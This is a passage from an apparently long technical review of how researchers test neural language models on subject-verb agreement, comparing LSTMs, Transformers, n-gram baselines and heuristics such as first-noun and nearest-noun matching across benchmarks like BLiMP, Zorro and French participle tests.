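The full network made many of its errors where English leaves out function words such as "that" and "of". Linzen and colleagues compared sentences with exactly one attractor and no other intervening noun. The error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with a relative clause introduced by a word such as "that", and 25% with a relative clause that lacked such a word, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". Relative clauses are hard even when the word is present, because they usually contain a second verb that agrees with the attractor, as "lists" agrees with "article" in the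 example.

The rise from 9.9% to 25% suggests that the network relied heavily on "that", but some of the rise may be due to differences in clause type. A writer can leave "that" out of "the farmer that the parents love" but not out of "the officers that love the skater", so the two groups of Wikipedia sentences probably contain different mixtures of clause types. Natural sentences often have this problem, since nobody constructed them to differ in only one respect.

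Noun compounds also caused errors. In "conservation refugees live in a world colored in shades of gray", the head noun is "refugees", but the network predicted a singular verb. The nearest-noun heuristic would have predicted the correct plural and the first-noun heuristic the incorrect singular, so the network was not simply following the nearest noun. Linzen and colleagues found this example by reading 200 of the 8,890 items that most of their 20 training runs got wrong. In another example, "the ship that the player drives has a very high speed", the network predicted a plural verb although the sentence has no plural noun, possibly because "drives" can also be a plural noun.

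### Learning agreement from next-word prediction

Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM language model of the same size only to predict the next word. Its overall error rate was 6.78%, higher than that of the noun-only baselines, which were trained directly on the task. With four attractors, it was wrong about 70% of the time. A network trained on whole sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical had an error rate of 2.5%, which shows that even indirect instruction helped a great deal.

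The language model may have been too small, since it had to predict every word with only 50 units. Linzen and colleagues therefore tested a Google language model with over a billion parameters, but its error rate was still 28.5% on sentences with a single attractor. They concluded that next-word prediction alone does not provide enough information to learn agreement.

Kuncoro and colleagues challenged this conclusion two years later. They trained an LSTM language model with 350 units and adjusted its training settings carefully. The error rates compare as follows:

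| Network | No attractors | One attractor | Four attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on verb number (Linzen and colleagues) | 0.4% (singular subjects), 1% (plural subjects) | 4.1% | 17.6% |
| LSTM language model, 50 units (Linzen and colleagues) | 7% | 33% | 70% |
| LSTM language model, 350 units (Kuncoro and colleagues) | 1.3% | 3.0% | 13.8% |

With four attractors, the larger language model did better than the network trained on verb number. Next-word prediction can evidently teach a network to choose the right verb form in most of these sentences. Size can't fully explain the result, because Google's model was much larger. Kuncoro and colleagues also report a 20% error rate with four attractors for a model trained on the same news text as Google's. Linzen and colleagues measured a higher error rate for Google's model with only one attractor. The settings and test details probably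 matter too.

They then gave networks information about sentence structure. An ordinary LSTM that received the parse tree as a string of extra symbols did no better than one without it. A recurrent neural network grammar, which combines the words of each phrase into a single representation before using it, reduced the error rate with four attractors to 9.4%. The parse trees came from a parser that had seen the whole sentence, including the verb, so they might have contained clues to the correct verb form. When the network produced its own parse from the words before the verb, the error rate fell further, to 7.1%, so such clues probably don't explain the improvement.

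The results with direct training do not depend on the LSTM design. According to Linzen and Baroni, Bernardy and Lappin (2017) had considerable success on the number-prediction task with gated recurrent units (GRUs), a related kind of recurrent network, and with convolutional networks, which are not recurrent. Linzen says their study replicated and extended the finding that errors increase with the number of attractors.

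### The first noun as a shortcut

A network that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets attractor sentences wrong, but one that matches it to the first noun usually gets them right, because the first noun is usually the subject. Sentences with four attractors are no better than sentences with one at detecting a network that relies on the first noun.

Linzen and Baroni report that LSTMs do use the number of the first noun as a cue. They cite *The perils of natural behaviour tests for unnatural models* (2018), by Kuncoro and co-authors, as evidence that LSTM language models pay undue attention to this cue even when the first noun is not the head of the subject. Kuncoro's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Syntactic Inductive Biases for Neural Language Models* (2022), describes a control condition that breaks the strong correlation between the number of the first noun and that of the verb, and compares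 networks with and without it. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) takes the evidence to mean that such heuristics account for at least part of the LSTMs' success.

Marvin and Linzen based their opposite conclusion on sentential complements such as "the bankers knew the officer smiles", on which their two LSTM language models scored 99% and 93%. Both findings can be correct, because a model can give a cue too much weight without always following it.

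A toy model, which comes from neither study, shows how. Suppose a network adds up three influences on the verb's number: the first noun with weight a, the last noun with weight b and the true subject with weight s. It then chooses the number with the larger total. The table covers the cases in which every noun other than the subject has the opposite number:

| Words before the verb | Nouns that favour the wrong form | Correct if |
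|---|---|---|
| the farmer near the parents | last | a + s > b |
| the bankers knew the officer | first | b + s > a |
| near the gardens the boy by the trees | first and last | s > a + b |

With a = 2, b = 1 and s = 1.5, the network gets the first two right and the third wrong. It passes Marvin and Linzen's test even though the first noun has more influence than the subject, because the last noun in a sentential complement is also the subject, so its two weights add together. The network makes an error only when both of the other nouns differ in number from the subject.

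The two tests are still informative together. If s were zero, a would have to be greater than b in the first row and less than b in the second. A network that passes both tests must therefore give some weight to the subject itself, or weight the other nouns differently in different types of sentence. The combined heuristic described earlier does the latter, by switching between the first noun and the nearest noun when certain words appear.

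### Training only on sentences with attractors

If ordinary text encourages shortcuts because it is so easy, training on harder sentences might lead a network to learn the rule. Linzen and colleagues tried a mild version of this by training their number-prediction network only on sentences with at least one noun, singular or plural, between subject and verb. Its error rate on sentences with one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%, but the same change slightly increased errors in the network that judged whole sentences.

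Bansal, Bhatt and Agarwal (2020), in *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well on easier ones?*, went further and removed every training sentence without an attractor. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on 97,842 of the remaining Wikipedia sentences, trained a second set on the same number of sentences in their natural proportions, and tested all of them on the same 157,000 sentences. Some were language models and some were classifiers that learned to label whole sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. These are the accuracies for the LSTMs:

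| LSTM and training sentences | No attractors | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, natural mix | 98% | 91% | 84% | 78% |
| Language model, attractors only | 89% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Classifier, natural mix | 97% | 93% | 87% | 82% |
| Classifier, attractors only | 60% | 98% | 96% | 97% |

The classifier trained on hard sentences was nearly perfect on them and not much better than chance on the easy ones. This is strong evidence that it had not learned to find the subject, since a procedure that finds "key" in "the key to the cabinets" should also find it in "the key". The language model declined less, to 89%. It learned from every word of its training sentences, which often contain other verbs right next to their subjects, so it had probably seen plenty of simple agreement.

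It is less clear what the networks learned instead. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the networks learned heuristics subtler than choosing the opposite of the nearest noun's number, but that these still fell short of the rule. They reject the simpler heuristic as a full explanation because over 30% of the intervening nouns in the training sentences had the same number as the subject, so the noun just before the verb sometimes indicated the correct verb form.

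Scores on Marvin and Linzen's constructed sentences suggest that the language models trained on attractor sentences relied partly on the first noun. After this training, the GRU model scored between 47% and 50% on verbs inside an object relative clause, where the first noun is not the subject, and between 86% and 94% across prepositional phrases and subject relatives, where it is the subject. A model that always matched the verb to the first noun would score 50% and 100%. It would also score 100% on the simplest sentences, such as "the author laughs", but the GRU reached only 84% on those, so this heuristic can't be the whole explanation. The LSTM model's accuracy also fell on sentences such as "the farmer near the parent smiles", in which both nouns have the same number and matching the verb to either one gives the right answer.

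The LSTM language model averaged 78% across all the constructed sentence types with either kind of training. Training on the harder sentences changed which items it got wrong but did not reduce the number of errors. One of the four designs, the ordered-neurons LSTM, has a built-in tendency to represent nested phrases, and it showed the same pattern. High accuracy on attractor sentences is therefore weak evidence for a structural rule when a network has trained on many of them.

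### Later models on natural sentences

Transformers further reduced error rates on hard natural sentences. Jia cites Yoav Goldberg's tests of BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018. Its error rate was 3–4% whether a sentence had one, two, three or four attractors, while the error rates of recurrent networks had risen steeply with each added attractor. Jia cautions that the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, partly because BERT fills in a missing word after seeing the words on both sides of it. In "the keys to the cabinet are on their hooks", for example, the word "their" after the verb also indicates a plural subject.

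BERT is small by 2026 standards, and its score does not measure how well current models perform. There is some reason to expect them to do better, since *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) found that LSTMs that predicted words better also tended to be more accurate on agreement. But Tran and colleagues' comparison of recurrent and attention networks suggests that this relationship may not hold across different designs. A current model's score on these sentences would also be hard to interpret, because the model may have already seen them with the correct verbs during training. The sentences come from Wikipedia, which developers routinely include in training text.

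## Template-built test suites and the simple baselines that pass them

Sentences that make hard agreement tests are rare in natural text, parsers make mistakes in finding them, and they tend to differ in several ways at once. Researchers can avoid the parsing mistakes by using sentences that linguists have analysed by hand, but Marvin and Linzen point out that these may include too few hard cases.

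Templates avoid all three problems. A program can generate thousands of examples of a rare construction, their structure is known in advance, and the same words can appear in every version. The designer also controls how often each combination of singular and plural nouns occurs. In a balanced template with two nouns, half of the items have one singular and one plural noun. However, a shortcut may work for every sentence from a template, as with the lookup table described earlier.

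### Marvin and Linzen's scores

Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 sentence pairs, roughly 250,000 of which test subject–verb agreement. They used separate templates for animate and inanimate subjects to keep the sentences reasonably plausible, which rules out combinations such as "the apple laughs". They tested three language models, all trained on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia.

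The simplest of the three models was a 5-gram model, which estimates a word's probability from the four words before it by counting how often the sequence occurs in the training text. If the sequence never occurs, the model falls back on shorter sequences and finally on the frequency of the word alone. The second model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. The third was a multi-task LSTM that also learned to predict a label for each word describing how it combines with its neighbours. The labels came from text annotated by linguists, so its training included explicit information about syntax. People recruited online also saw both sentences of a pair and chose the more acceptable one.

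| Sentence type | 5-gram | LSTM | Multi-task LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 79% | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| In a sentential complement | 79% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Short coordination | 51% | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Long coordination | 50% | 61% | 81% | 82% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 50% | 57% | 69% | 85% |
| Across a subject relative | 50% | 56% | 74% | 88% |
| Across an object relative | 50% | 50% | 57% | 85% |
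| The same without "that" | 50% | 52% | 52% | 82% |
| Inside an object relative | 50% | 84% | 89% | 78% |
| The same without "that" | 50% | 71% | 81% | 79% |
| Average of the ten types | 56% | 71% | 79% | 86% |

The averages in the last row are not in the paper. The first-noun heuristic would average 85% on these ten types, better than both networks and about as well as people, so an overall score is of little use for telling a syntactic rule from a heuristic.

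The scores for individual types are more informative. The nearest-noun heuristic would score 50% on the five types from long coordination to the object relative without "that", and 100% on the other five. The LSTM performed broadly like the heuristic, scoring between 50% and 61% on the first group and between 71% and 99% on the second. The multi-task network did clearly better than the heuristic on long coordination, prepositional phrases and subject relatives, but hardly better across object relatives. People scored at least 78% on every type.

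The LSTM's accuracy also depended on which verb it had to inflect. On simple sentences it was always right with "is" and "are" but only 60% right with "swims". Marvin and Linzen suggest that the network may have learned the number of rare verbs less well, and note that its accuracy would not vary by verb if its knowledge of the rule were fully abstract.

### What the four number combinations reveal

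The LSTM's 50% accuracy across an object relative looks like guessing. Marvin and Linzen also report accuracy for each combination of singular and plural nouns in sentences such as "the authors that the minister likes laugh". The next table converts these figures to the share of pairs in which each model, or the human participants, preferred the singular verb. This share equals the accuracy when the subject is singular and 100% minus the accuracy when it is plural.

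| Subject ("author") | Other noun ("minister") | LSTM chose singular | Multi-task LSTM chose singular | People chose singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 83% | 77% | 96% |
| singular | plural | 51% | 30% | 90% |
| plural | singular | 82% | 47% | 23% |
| plural | plural | 50% | 27% | 20% |

For people, making the subject plural lowered the share of singular verbs by at least 70 percentage points, while making the other noun plural lowered it by only 3 to 6. For the LSTM, the subject's number changed this share by about one point, and the other noun's number changed it by 32. Its choices were systematic, but they depended on the wrong noun and a general preference for singular verbs. The multi-task network was in between. The subject's number changed the share by 30 points when the other noun was singular, but by only 3 when it was plural.

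The LSTM did not show the same preference for singular verbs on the verb inside the relative clause, such as "likes" in "the author that the minister likes laughs". It made the most errors on that verb when both nouns were singular (73% correct, against 81% to 91% for the other combinations). Marvin and Linzen suggest that it may have learned to expect a plural verb after several nouns. A test that used only sentences whose nouns differed in number would have missed this.

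The LSTM did better than people on the verb inside the relative clause. People chose correctly 94% of the time when both nouns were singular, but only 72% to 76% otherwise. Marvin and Linzen conclude that people confuse the two subjects, whereas the networks' errors come mainly from whichever noun is close to the verb. A model can therefore score highly on one sentence type while processing it differently from people.

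The scoring method may also explain some of the LSTM's low scores. Marvin and Linzen compared whole sentences, but their word-by-word plots for object relatives show that the LSTM typically gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one.

### BLiMP and the leftmost noun

*BLiMP*, by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, applies the template method to many more rules of English grammar. The benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, and six of the sets test subject–verb agreement. The majority choice of human judges matches the intended answer in 96.4% of cases.

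Vázquez Martínez and colleagues examined how these six sets are constructed. In four of them, the subject is right next to the verb, so the nearest-noun heuristic gives the correct answer. The other two have a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, in a phrase attached to the subject in one set and in a relative clause in the other. But the subject is always the first noun, so the first-noun heuristic gives the correct answer in all six sets.

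This conclusion comes from the structure of the sentences, not from a measured score. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tested hand-written rules on the six sets, but these rules relied on spelling and got only about 50% to 74% of the pairs right. One rule accepts a sentence if it has an odd number of words ending in "s". It works for simple regular cases because "the boy runs" and "the boys run" each have one such word, while "the boy run" has none and "the boys runs" has two. To apply the first-noun rule properly, a program would also need to recognise nouns and know that "children" is plural.

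Warstadt and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model trained on about three billion words of news text. According to Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, it came close to the neural models on the four sets with adjacent subjects but fell far below chance on the two with distracting nouns. The neural models also scored lower on the distractor sets, by up to 20.5 points. Averaging all six sets hides most of this difference because two thirds of the items are easy.

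Choosing words at random also gives *BLiMP* odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Its creators argue that this does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that oddness may interact with the grammatical rule, and cite evidence that implausible meanings can affect people's judgements even when they choose between two sentences.

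### A small Transformer against 5-grams and hand-written rules

Huebner and colleagues (2021) trained BabyBERTa, a small Transformer, on about five million words of speech to children. Because many of the words in *BLiMP* are missing from such training data, they built Zorro, a similar template-based benchmark with a simpler vocabulary and 23 sets of pairs. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues compared BabyBERTa with two 5-gram models trained on the same speech, one that counted sequences of words and one that counted sequences of word-class tags. They also wrote a simple rule for each set by hand.

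| Benchmark | BabyBERTa | Word 5-gram | Tag 5-gram | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 78.91% | 63.44% | 57.59% | 93.97% |
| BLiMP | 60.72% | 50.72% | 37.93% | 84.35% |

At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 Zorro sets and on about a third of the 67 *BLiMP* sets (21 in the paper's text, 23 in its summary table). But BabyBERTa beat both 5-gram models on every subject–verb agreement set in both benchmarks. The 5-gram results therefore give strong reason to doubt some other grammatical tests, but less reason to doubt the agreement tests.

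Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also found that at least one of the two 5-gram models was right on 83% of the Zorro pairs and 68% of the BLiMP pairs. They take a high figure as a sign that surface properties are sufficient. But two models guessing independently would reach 75%, so the measure adds little.

One of their arguments for considering Zorro the weaker benchmark also needs correcting. They write that the word 5-gram scored 78.91% on Zorro, and contrast this with the 60.5% that the larger 5-gram trained on news scored on *BLiMP*. But their tables show that 78.91% is BabyBERTa's score and that the word 5-gram scored 63.44%, so most of the contrast disappears. The hand-written rules are better evidence, because they solved 14 of Zorro's 23 sets perfectly but only 14 of *BLiMP*'s 67.

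Zorro's subject–verb sets make the difference between the baselines especially clear:

| Zorro set | BabyBERTa | Word 5-gram | Tag 5-gram | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a simple question | 92% | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| In a question with an auxiliary | 91% | 59% | 80% | 98% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 73% | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| Across a relative clause | 65% | 51% | 46% | 96% |

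For the last two sets, the rule accepts a sentence if the second word ends in "s" and the verb is plural, or if neither is true. It accepts "the lie on the foot is flat" because "lie" doesn't end in "s" and "is" is singular. The rule is a crude version of the first-noun heuristic, and its remaining errors are due to "feet" and "children", which are plural but don't end in "s". The 5-gram models are at or near chance on these sets, while this rule is almost perfect even though it ignores syntax.

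The rules' high averages are not fully comparable to a model's score, because people who had seen the templates wrote a separate rule for each set, whereas BabyBERTa had to use what it had learned from speech to children. The rules prove that the tests can be solved without syntax, but BabyBERTa's scores suggest that it didn't solve them the same way. A model that reliably matched the verb to the first noun would have scored close to 100% on agreement across prepositional phrases. BabyBERTa got only 29% and 36% on *BLiMP*'s two distractor sets, probably because of the distracting nouns.

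### Earlier cases of simple baselines passing a test

Kam and colleagues (2008) had found a similar problem with English questions, as Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note. In these questions, an auxiliary verb such as "is" moves to the front, and the sentence's structure determines which auxiliary moves. Yet a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before it, did as well as the neural networks of the time at picking the grammatical question from template-built pairs. For example, a model could choose "is the boy who is tall happy" over "is the boy who tall is happy" because "who tall" is an unusual sequence, without knowing which auxiliary should have moved.

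Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, re-examined an experiment on relative clauses by Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen. The experiment used priming rather than agreement. In psychology, priming is the effect where people expect a sentence structure more after they have just encountered it. Prasad and colleagues gave trained LSTMs 20 more sentences of one type and measured how much this raised the probability the networks assigned to new sentences of the same type and of other types. The increase was larger for the same type, which they took as evidence that the networks represented the structure.

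Kodner and Gupta repeated the experiment with two baselines that could not use syntax. The first, an n-gram model that used sequences of up to four words, also gained more on sentences of the same type for six of the seven types. The second used the original LSTMs but shuffled the words in each of the 20 extra sentences, which destroyed their structure and left only their vocabulary. When tested on normal sentences, the networks still gained more on the same type for six of the seven types.

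A reasonable defence of the original result is that both baselines showed smaller effects than the LSTMs. The n-gram model's effect was roughly a tenth the size of the shuffled LSTMs' effect. Neither baseline reproduced every pattern, either. When the sentence types were grouped into relative clauses and coordinations, the n-gram model showed a significant effect only after coordinations, and the shuffled LSTMs only after relative clauses. Kodner and Gupta answer that the original experiment counted any significant difference as success, without specifying how large it had to be. They suspect that word order and vocabulary together account for the LSTMs' larger effect, but they did not test a baseline that combined the two.

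A shuffled-input baseline would also be useful for agreement. Suppose a model receives the words of "the farmer near the parents" in random order. If the same nouns appear equally often as subject and as distracting noun, the model can't identify the subject. It can choose the correct verb form whenever both nouns have the same number but has to guess when they differ, so it can score at most 75% on a balanced test. A higher score would mean that the choice of words reveals the answer, perhaps because some nouns appear only as subjects.

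### What a failing 5-gram model excludes

Agreement tests usually pass this kind of check. Marvin and Linzen's 5-gram model scored almost exactly 50% on all the long-distance types, which they took to suggest that a good score requires syntactic representations. The result does rule out one explanation, that a network succeeds by remembering common short word sequences. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues agree that neural models that do well on *BLiMP*'s distractor sets must have learned some long-distance pattern, though it may be either the structural rule or "agree with the leftmost noun".

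Such baselines can also reveal a flaw in a test. In another part of Marvin and Linzen's suite, the models had to assign a higher probability to "no students have ever lived here" than to "most students have ever lived here". The 5-gram model got only 6% of these pairs right, probably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". This bias towards the wrong answer makes the networks' low scores on these pairs hard to interpret. For long-distance agreement, a baseline score of 50% shows that word frequencies favour neither answer overall.

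A 5-gram model can fail where a local heuristic succeeds. Inside an object relative, as in "the farmer that the parents love swims", the verb "love" directly follows its subject. The nearest-noun heuristic is right every time, but the 5-gram model scored 50%. It counts sequences of particular words and has no category for plural nouns. If "parents love" is missing from its training text, examples of "parents like" and "teachers love" don't help.

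The same limitation explains its 79% on simple sentences, where the nearest-noun heuristic would also score 100%. Marvin and Linzen note that some combinations of subject and verb never occurred in the training text, and for those the model chose the more frequent verb form. If it got every combination it had seen right, and half of the rest, it must have seen about 58% of all the combinations, because 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79.

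A 5-gram model can fail at agreement across a prepositional phrase even when the subject is among the four words it uses. When it predicts the verb after "the farmer near the parents", those words are "farmer near the parents". It fails because that exact sequence is almost certainly absent from its training text. A different method using the last four words might still succeed.

Counting word classes instead of words should help with this problem, and it did on Zorro's simple questions, where the tag 5-gram scored 91% and the word 5-gram scored 61%. The tag 5-gram still scored only 50% on agreement across prepositional phrases. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues warn that their tagger was not very accurate on ungrammatical sentences, which may have lowered these scores.

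An n-gram model can fail a test that the first-noun heuristic passes, because the first noun may be any distance from the verb. Zorro's second-word rule is a direct example. To find out whether a heuristic can pass a test, a researcher has to apply that heuristic to the test items.

### Newer suites from treebanks and from linguists

Two recent projects do not use templates for whole sentences. *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, published in January 2026, takes sentences from treebanks, collections of text with the grammatical structure marked. A program finds a verb and its subject, looks up another form of the verb in a dictionary of word forms and substitutes it, so "The boys walk" becomes "The boys walks". The resulting sentences are varied and natural, and some have structures that a template designer might not have considered.

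The method has to check that the altered sentence is ungrammatical. In Dutch treebanks, 98.9% of plural subjects that precede their verb have a plural verb, so changing the verb to the singular creates an error. In Turkish the share is 16.1%, because plural marking on the verb is optional. The program therefore tests whether the share is significantly above or below 90%. It discards a type of agreement if the share is significantly below 90% and marks it as uncertain if the difference from 90% isn't significant.

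The program also corrects for the scarcity of hard sentences. It keeps at most 100 pairs for each type of agreement and gives unusual sentences a higher chance of selection. The features that count include the distance between subject and verb and whether the words between them match the subject in number. For a sentence with features x₁, x₂ and so on, the weight is

1 / (P(x₁) × P(x₂) × …)

where P is the frequency of the feature in the available sentences. If mismatching words occur in 5% of sentences, those sentences get a weight of 20, and the others get about 1.05. With only this feature and a large supply of sentences, half of the selected items would have a mismatch. Several features at once, or a shortage of suitable sentences, will make the balance less exact.

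The result is 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, including 770 pairs in English. The larger models reported for English score between 96.0% and 99.5%. These are openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters, such as Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, and not the leading commercial systems of 2026. A score of 99.5% means only about four errors, so the English set can hardly distinguish the best models. Some English pairs test person ("he is" against "he am"), so they don't measure whether a model confuses two nouns of different number.

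The published tables give scores by language and type of agreement, but not by the number of attractors or the position of the subject, so it is unclear how many pairs the nearest-noun or first-noun heuristic would get wrong. A statistical analysis across languages does show that mismatching words between subject and verb reduce the models' preference for the correct sentence, while matching words increase it. Greater distance between subject and verb does not reduce it. These findings agree with the early LSTM results on Wikipedia and suggest that attractors still influence models that usually choose correctly.

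Táboas García and Wanner (2025), in *Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models*, used more than 5,000 sentences that linguists wrote by hand. The sentences cover Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Russian, and test agreement of verbs, adjectives, participles and determiners. Each of the three Romance languages has 68 items for subject–verb agreement. Of these, 24 are simple sentences and 44 have a relative clause with an attractor, as in the Portuguese for "the plumbers who helped the bricklayer work on Saturdays".

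These items therefore test the nearest-noun heuristic well. But in all the paper's Romance examples of subject–verb agreement, the subject is the first noun. If the remaining items have the same form, the first-noun heuristic would solve them all, as it does in *BLiMP*.

Táboas García and Wanner don't report accuracy. For each item, they calculate

P(correct form) / (P(correct form) + P(wrong form))

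and average the result if there are several wrong forms. A model that always gives the correct form 60% of this combined probability scores 0.6, although it would have an accuracy of 100%. The best of the seven multilingual models was Salamandra, with 7.8 billion parameters and an average of 0.93 over all types of agreement. The best single-language model, a Portuguese one, reached 0.95.

The hardest suite for the strongest models tests adjectives that describe either the subject or the object, with an attractor in between. In a simpler item without an attractor, "the tennis player left the racket destroyed", the adjective has to agree with "racket", not the first noun. Salamandra scored only 0.52 on the Russian version with attractors. That is consistent with the model relying on the first noun, but these sentences also require it to work out which noun the adjective describes, so they may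 be harder for other reasons.

Táboas García and Wanner also changed the word order in some Spanish sentences. In the original Spanish version of "the bricklayers whom the plumber helped work on Saturdays", the order is "bricklayers – helped – plumber – work", with the attractor right before the main verb. They moved "plumber" in front of "helped", expecting this to make the task easier, but most models did worse. Neither the first-noun nor the last-noun heuristic predicts a change, because the first and last nouns before the main verb are the same in both versions. They suspect that the two adjacent verbs caused the drop, and conclude that the models may depend more on frequent patterns than on abstract structure. Because the scores measure shares of probability, the models may have given the correct verb a smaller share without choosing the wrong verb more often.

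## Sorting test items by how many heuristics solve them

Instead of writing new sentences to defeat a heuristic, researchers can run the heuristic on an existing test and look closely at the items it gets wrong. Li and colleagues did this in their 2021 study of a kind of French agreement that English lacks. Evidence from outside English is scarce. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review of research on what Transformers know about syntax, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) find that the field concentrates too heavily on English and on a single model, BERT.

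### A participle that agrees with its object

A French past participle used with "avoir" ("to have") agrees with its direct object if the object comes before the participle. In "les offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("the offers that the director has accepted"), the participle ends in "-es" because "offres" is feminine and plural. Strictly, the direct object is the pronoun "que", which looks the same in the singular and plural and takes its number from its antecedent, the noun it refers to (here "offres"). The antecedent is never right next to the participle, and the auxiliary "a" between them agrees with "directeur".

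Li and colleagues tested only number agreement. They parsed 8.6 million sentences from French books on Project Gutenberg and extracted 68,497 with this construction, excluding any in which the participle did not match its antecedent. They then trained an LSTM and a Transformer on 80 million words of French Wikipedia and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the singular and plural participle, given the words before it. The Transformer had over twice as many parameters, so the comparison between the two architectures did not control for model size.

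| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last word marked for number | 60.3% |
| Always singular | 65% |
| First noun | 69.5% |
| Majority number | 70.0% |
| LSTM | 80.8% |
| Last noun | 88.6% |
| Transformer | 93.5% |

The last-noun heuristic scores almost eight points higher than the LSTM and within five points of the Transformer, probably because the subject of the relative clause is often a pronoun. In "les offres qu'il a acceptées" ("the offers that he has accepted"), the last noun before the participle is the antecedent, "offres". The heuristic that uses the last word marked for number does worse than always choosing the singular, because that word is usually the auxiliary, which agrees with the subject of the relative clause instead of the antecedent.

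### Five groups of items

Li and colleagues sorted the items by how many of the four heuristics give the correct form. In the examples, "le nombre d'offres" means "the number of offers".

| Heuristics that are right | Example | Items | Share | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées | 32,311 | 47.2% | 96.4% | 99.0% |
| 3 (all but first noun) | le nombre d'offres qu'ils ont acceptées | 13,222 | 19.3% | 84.0% | 95.1% |
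| 2 (first and last noun) | les offres qu'il a acceptées | 8,869 | 12.9% | 66.5% | 89.5% |
| 1 (first noun) | les offres que le directeur a acceptées | 10,946 | 16.0% | 55.7% | 84.2% |
| 0 | le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées | 3,149 | 4.6% | 34.9% | 74.1% |

The brackets describe the example, not the whole group. In another item of the "1" group, the successful heuristic may be a different one.

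A model that followed any one of the four heuristics would score 0% on the last group, where chance is 50%. The LSTM scores 34.9%, while the Transformer is right three times out of four. Li and colleagues conclude that Transformers, unlike LSTMs, extract a non-trivial amount of syntactic information.

The overall score hides this difference because all four heuristics solve nearly half the items, while the zero-heuristic group can contribute at most 4.6 points. A procedure that was right whenever at least one heuristic was right, and wrong on everything else, would score 95.4%, more than the Transformer. If the five groups had equal weight, the LSTM would score 67.5% and the Transformer 88.4%, and the gap between them would grow from 13 points to 21. (These calculations, like the others in this section that combine published figures, are original.)

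Items in the same group may be solved by different heuristics. The last-noun heuristic is wrong on 11.4% of all items, or about 7,800. Of these, 3,149 are in the zero-heuristic group, which leaves about 4,700 across all the other groups. The group with one successful heuristic has 10,946 items, so the last noun gives the right answer in at least 6,200 of them. The Transformer's 84.2% on this group is therefore weaker evidence against the last-noun heuristic than it first appears.

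*How Distributed are Distributed Representations?* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, 2022) sorts almost the same test set by number of attractors and reports that the Transformer was right on 95.4% of items with none, 82.8% with one and 71.4% with two. This method puts 88% of the items in the easiest group because it ignores everything before the antecedent. In "le nombre d'offres qu'il a acceptées", there is no attractor between "offres" and the participle, but agreeing with the first noun, "nombre", still gives the wrong answer.

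### Shuffled, nonce and mirrored sentences

Li and colleagues ran three controls that changed the test sentences. They shuffled the words before the participle, replaced the content words with random words of the same class, and reversed the number of the antecedent and participle.

| Test set | LSTM, all items | Transformer, all items | LSTM, zero heuristics | Transformer, zero heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
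| Original | 80.8% | 93.5% | 34.9% | 74.1% |
| Shuffled | 69.0% | 70.4% | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Nonce | 78.1% | 92.6% | 32.3% | 69.1% |
| Mirror | 59.8% | 81.3% | not reported | not reported |

With the words shuffled, both models still got 87% or 88% of the easiest group right. Their overall scores were close to the 70.0% of the majority-number heuristic, which gives the same answer in any word order. On the zero-heuristic group, shuffling lowered the Transformer's accuracy by 41.5 points and the LSTM's by only 4.7, so the LSTM had evidently gained little from word order on these items. Nonce words changed accuracy only slightly, so familiar word combinations can't explain most of either model's success.

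The mirror set reversed the number of the noun and its participle, turning "les offres que le directeur a acceptées" into "l'offre que le directeur a acceptée". Both models did much worse on it, and Li and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. A change in the mix of items may explain part of the drop. The reversal raised the share of plural items from 35% to 65%, and both models were already worse on plurals in the original set (51.6% for the LSTM and 83.5% for the Transformer, against 96.4% and 98.9% on singulars). If each model had kept its original accuracy on singulars and plurals, the new proportions alone would have reduced the LSTM to 67.2% and the Transformer to 88.9%.

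That leaves a further drop of about 7.5 points for each model, probably because the procedure changes the number of the antecedent and its modifiers but not of the other nouns. "Les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées", which all four heuristics solve, becomes "l'offre que les directeurs ont acceptée", in which "directeurs" and "ont" both point to the wrong form. The mirror set is therefore harder as well as more plural, so its scores don't measure frequency bias alone.

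### The noun before "que"

The conclusion that Transformers go beyond heuristics depends on which heuristics are scored. In the 2021 paper, Li and colleagues mention a more specialised heuristic that they did not score, which is to agree with the first noun to the left of the relative pronoun. In their example of a zero-heuristic item, "le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées", this heuristic picks "offres" and gives the correct plural. It fails when a phrase separates the antecedent from "que". In "les propositions de la fédération qu'il a faites" ("the proposals of the federation that he has made"), it would pick "fédération" and give the singular.

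A year later, the same researchers tested the procedure of looking for one word and copying the number of the noun before it. Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, report that it gets 95.7% of the participles right on the full test. Their 127-million-parameter Transformers, trained for longer than those in the earlier study, got 94.6%.

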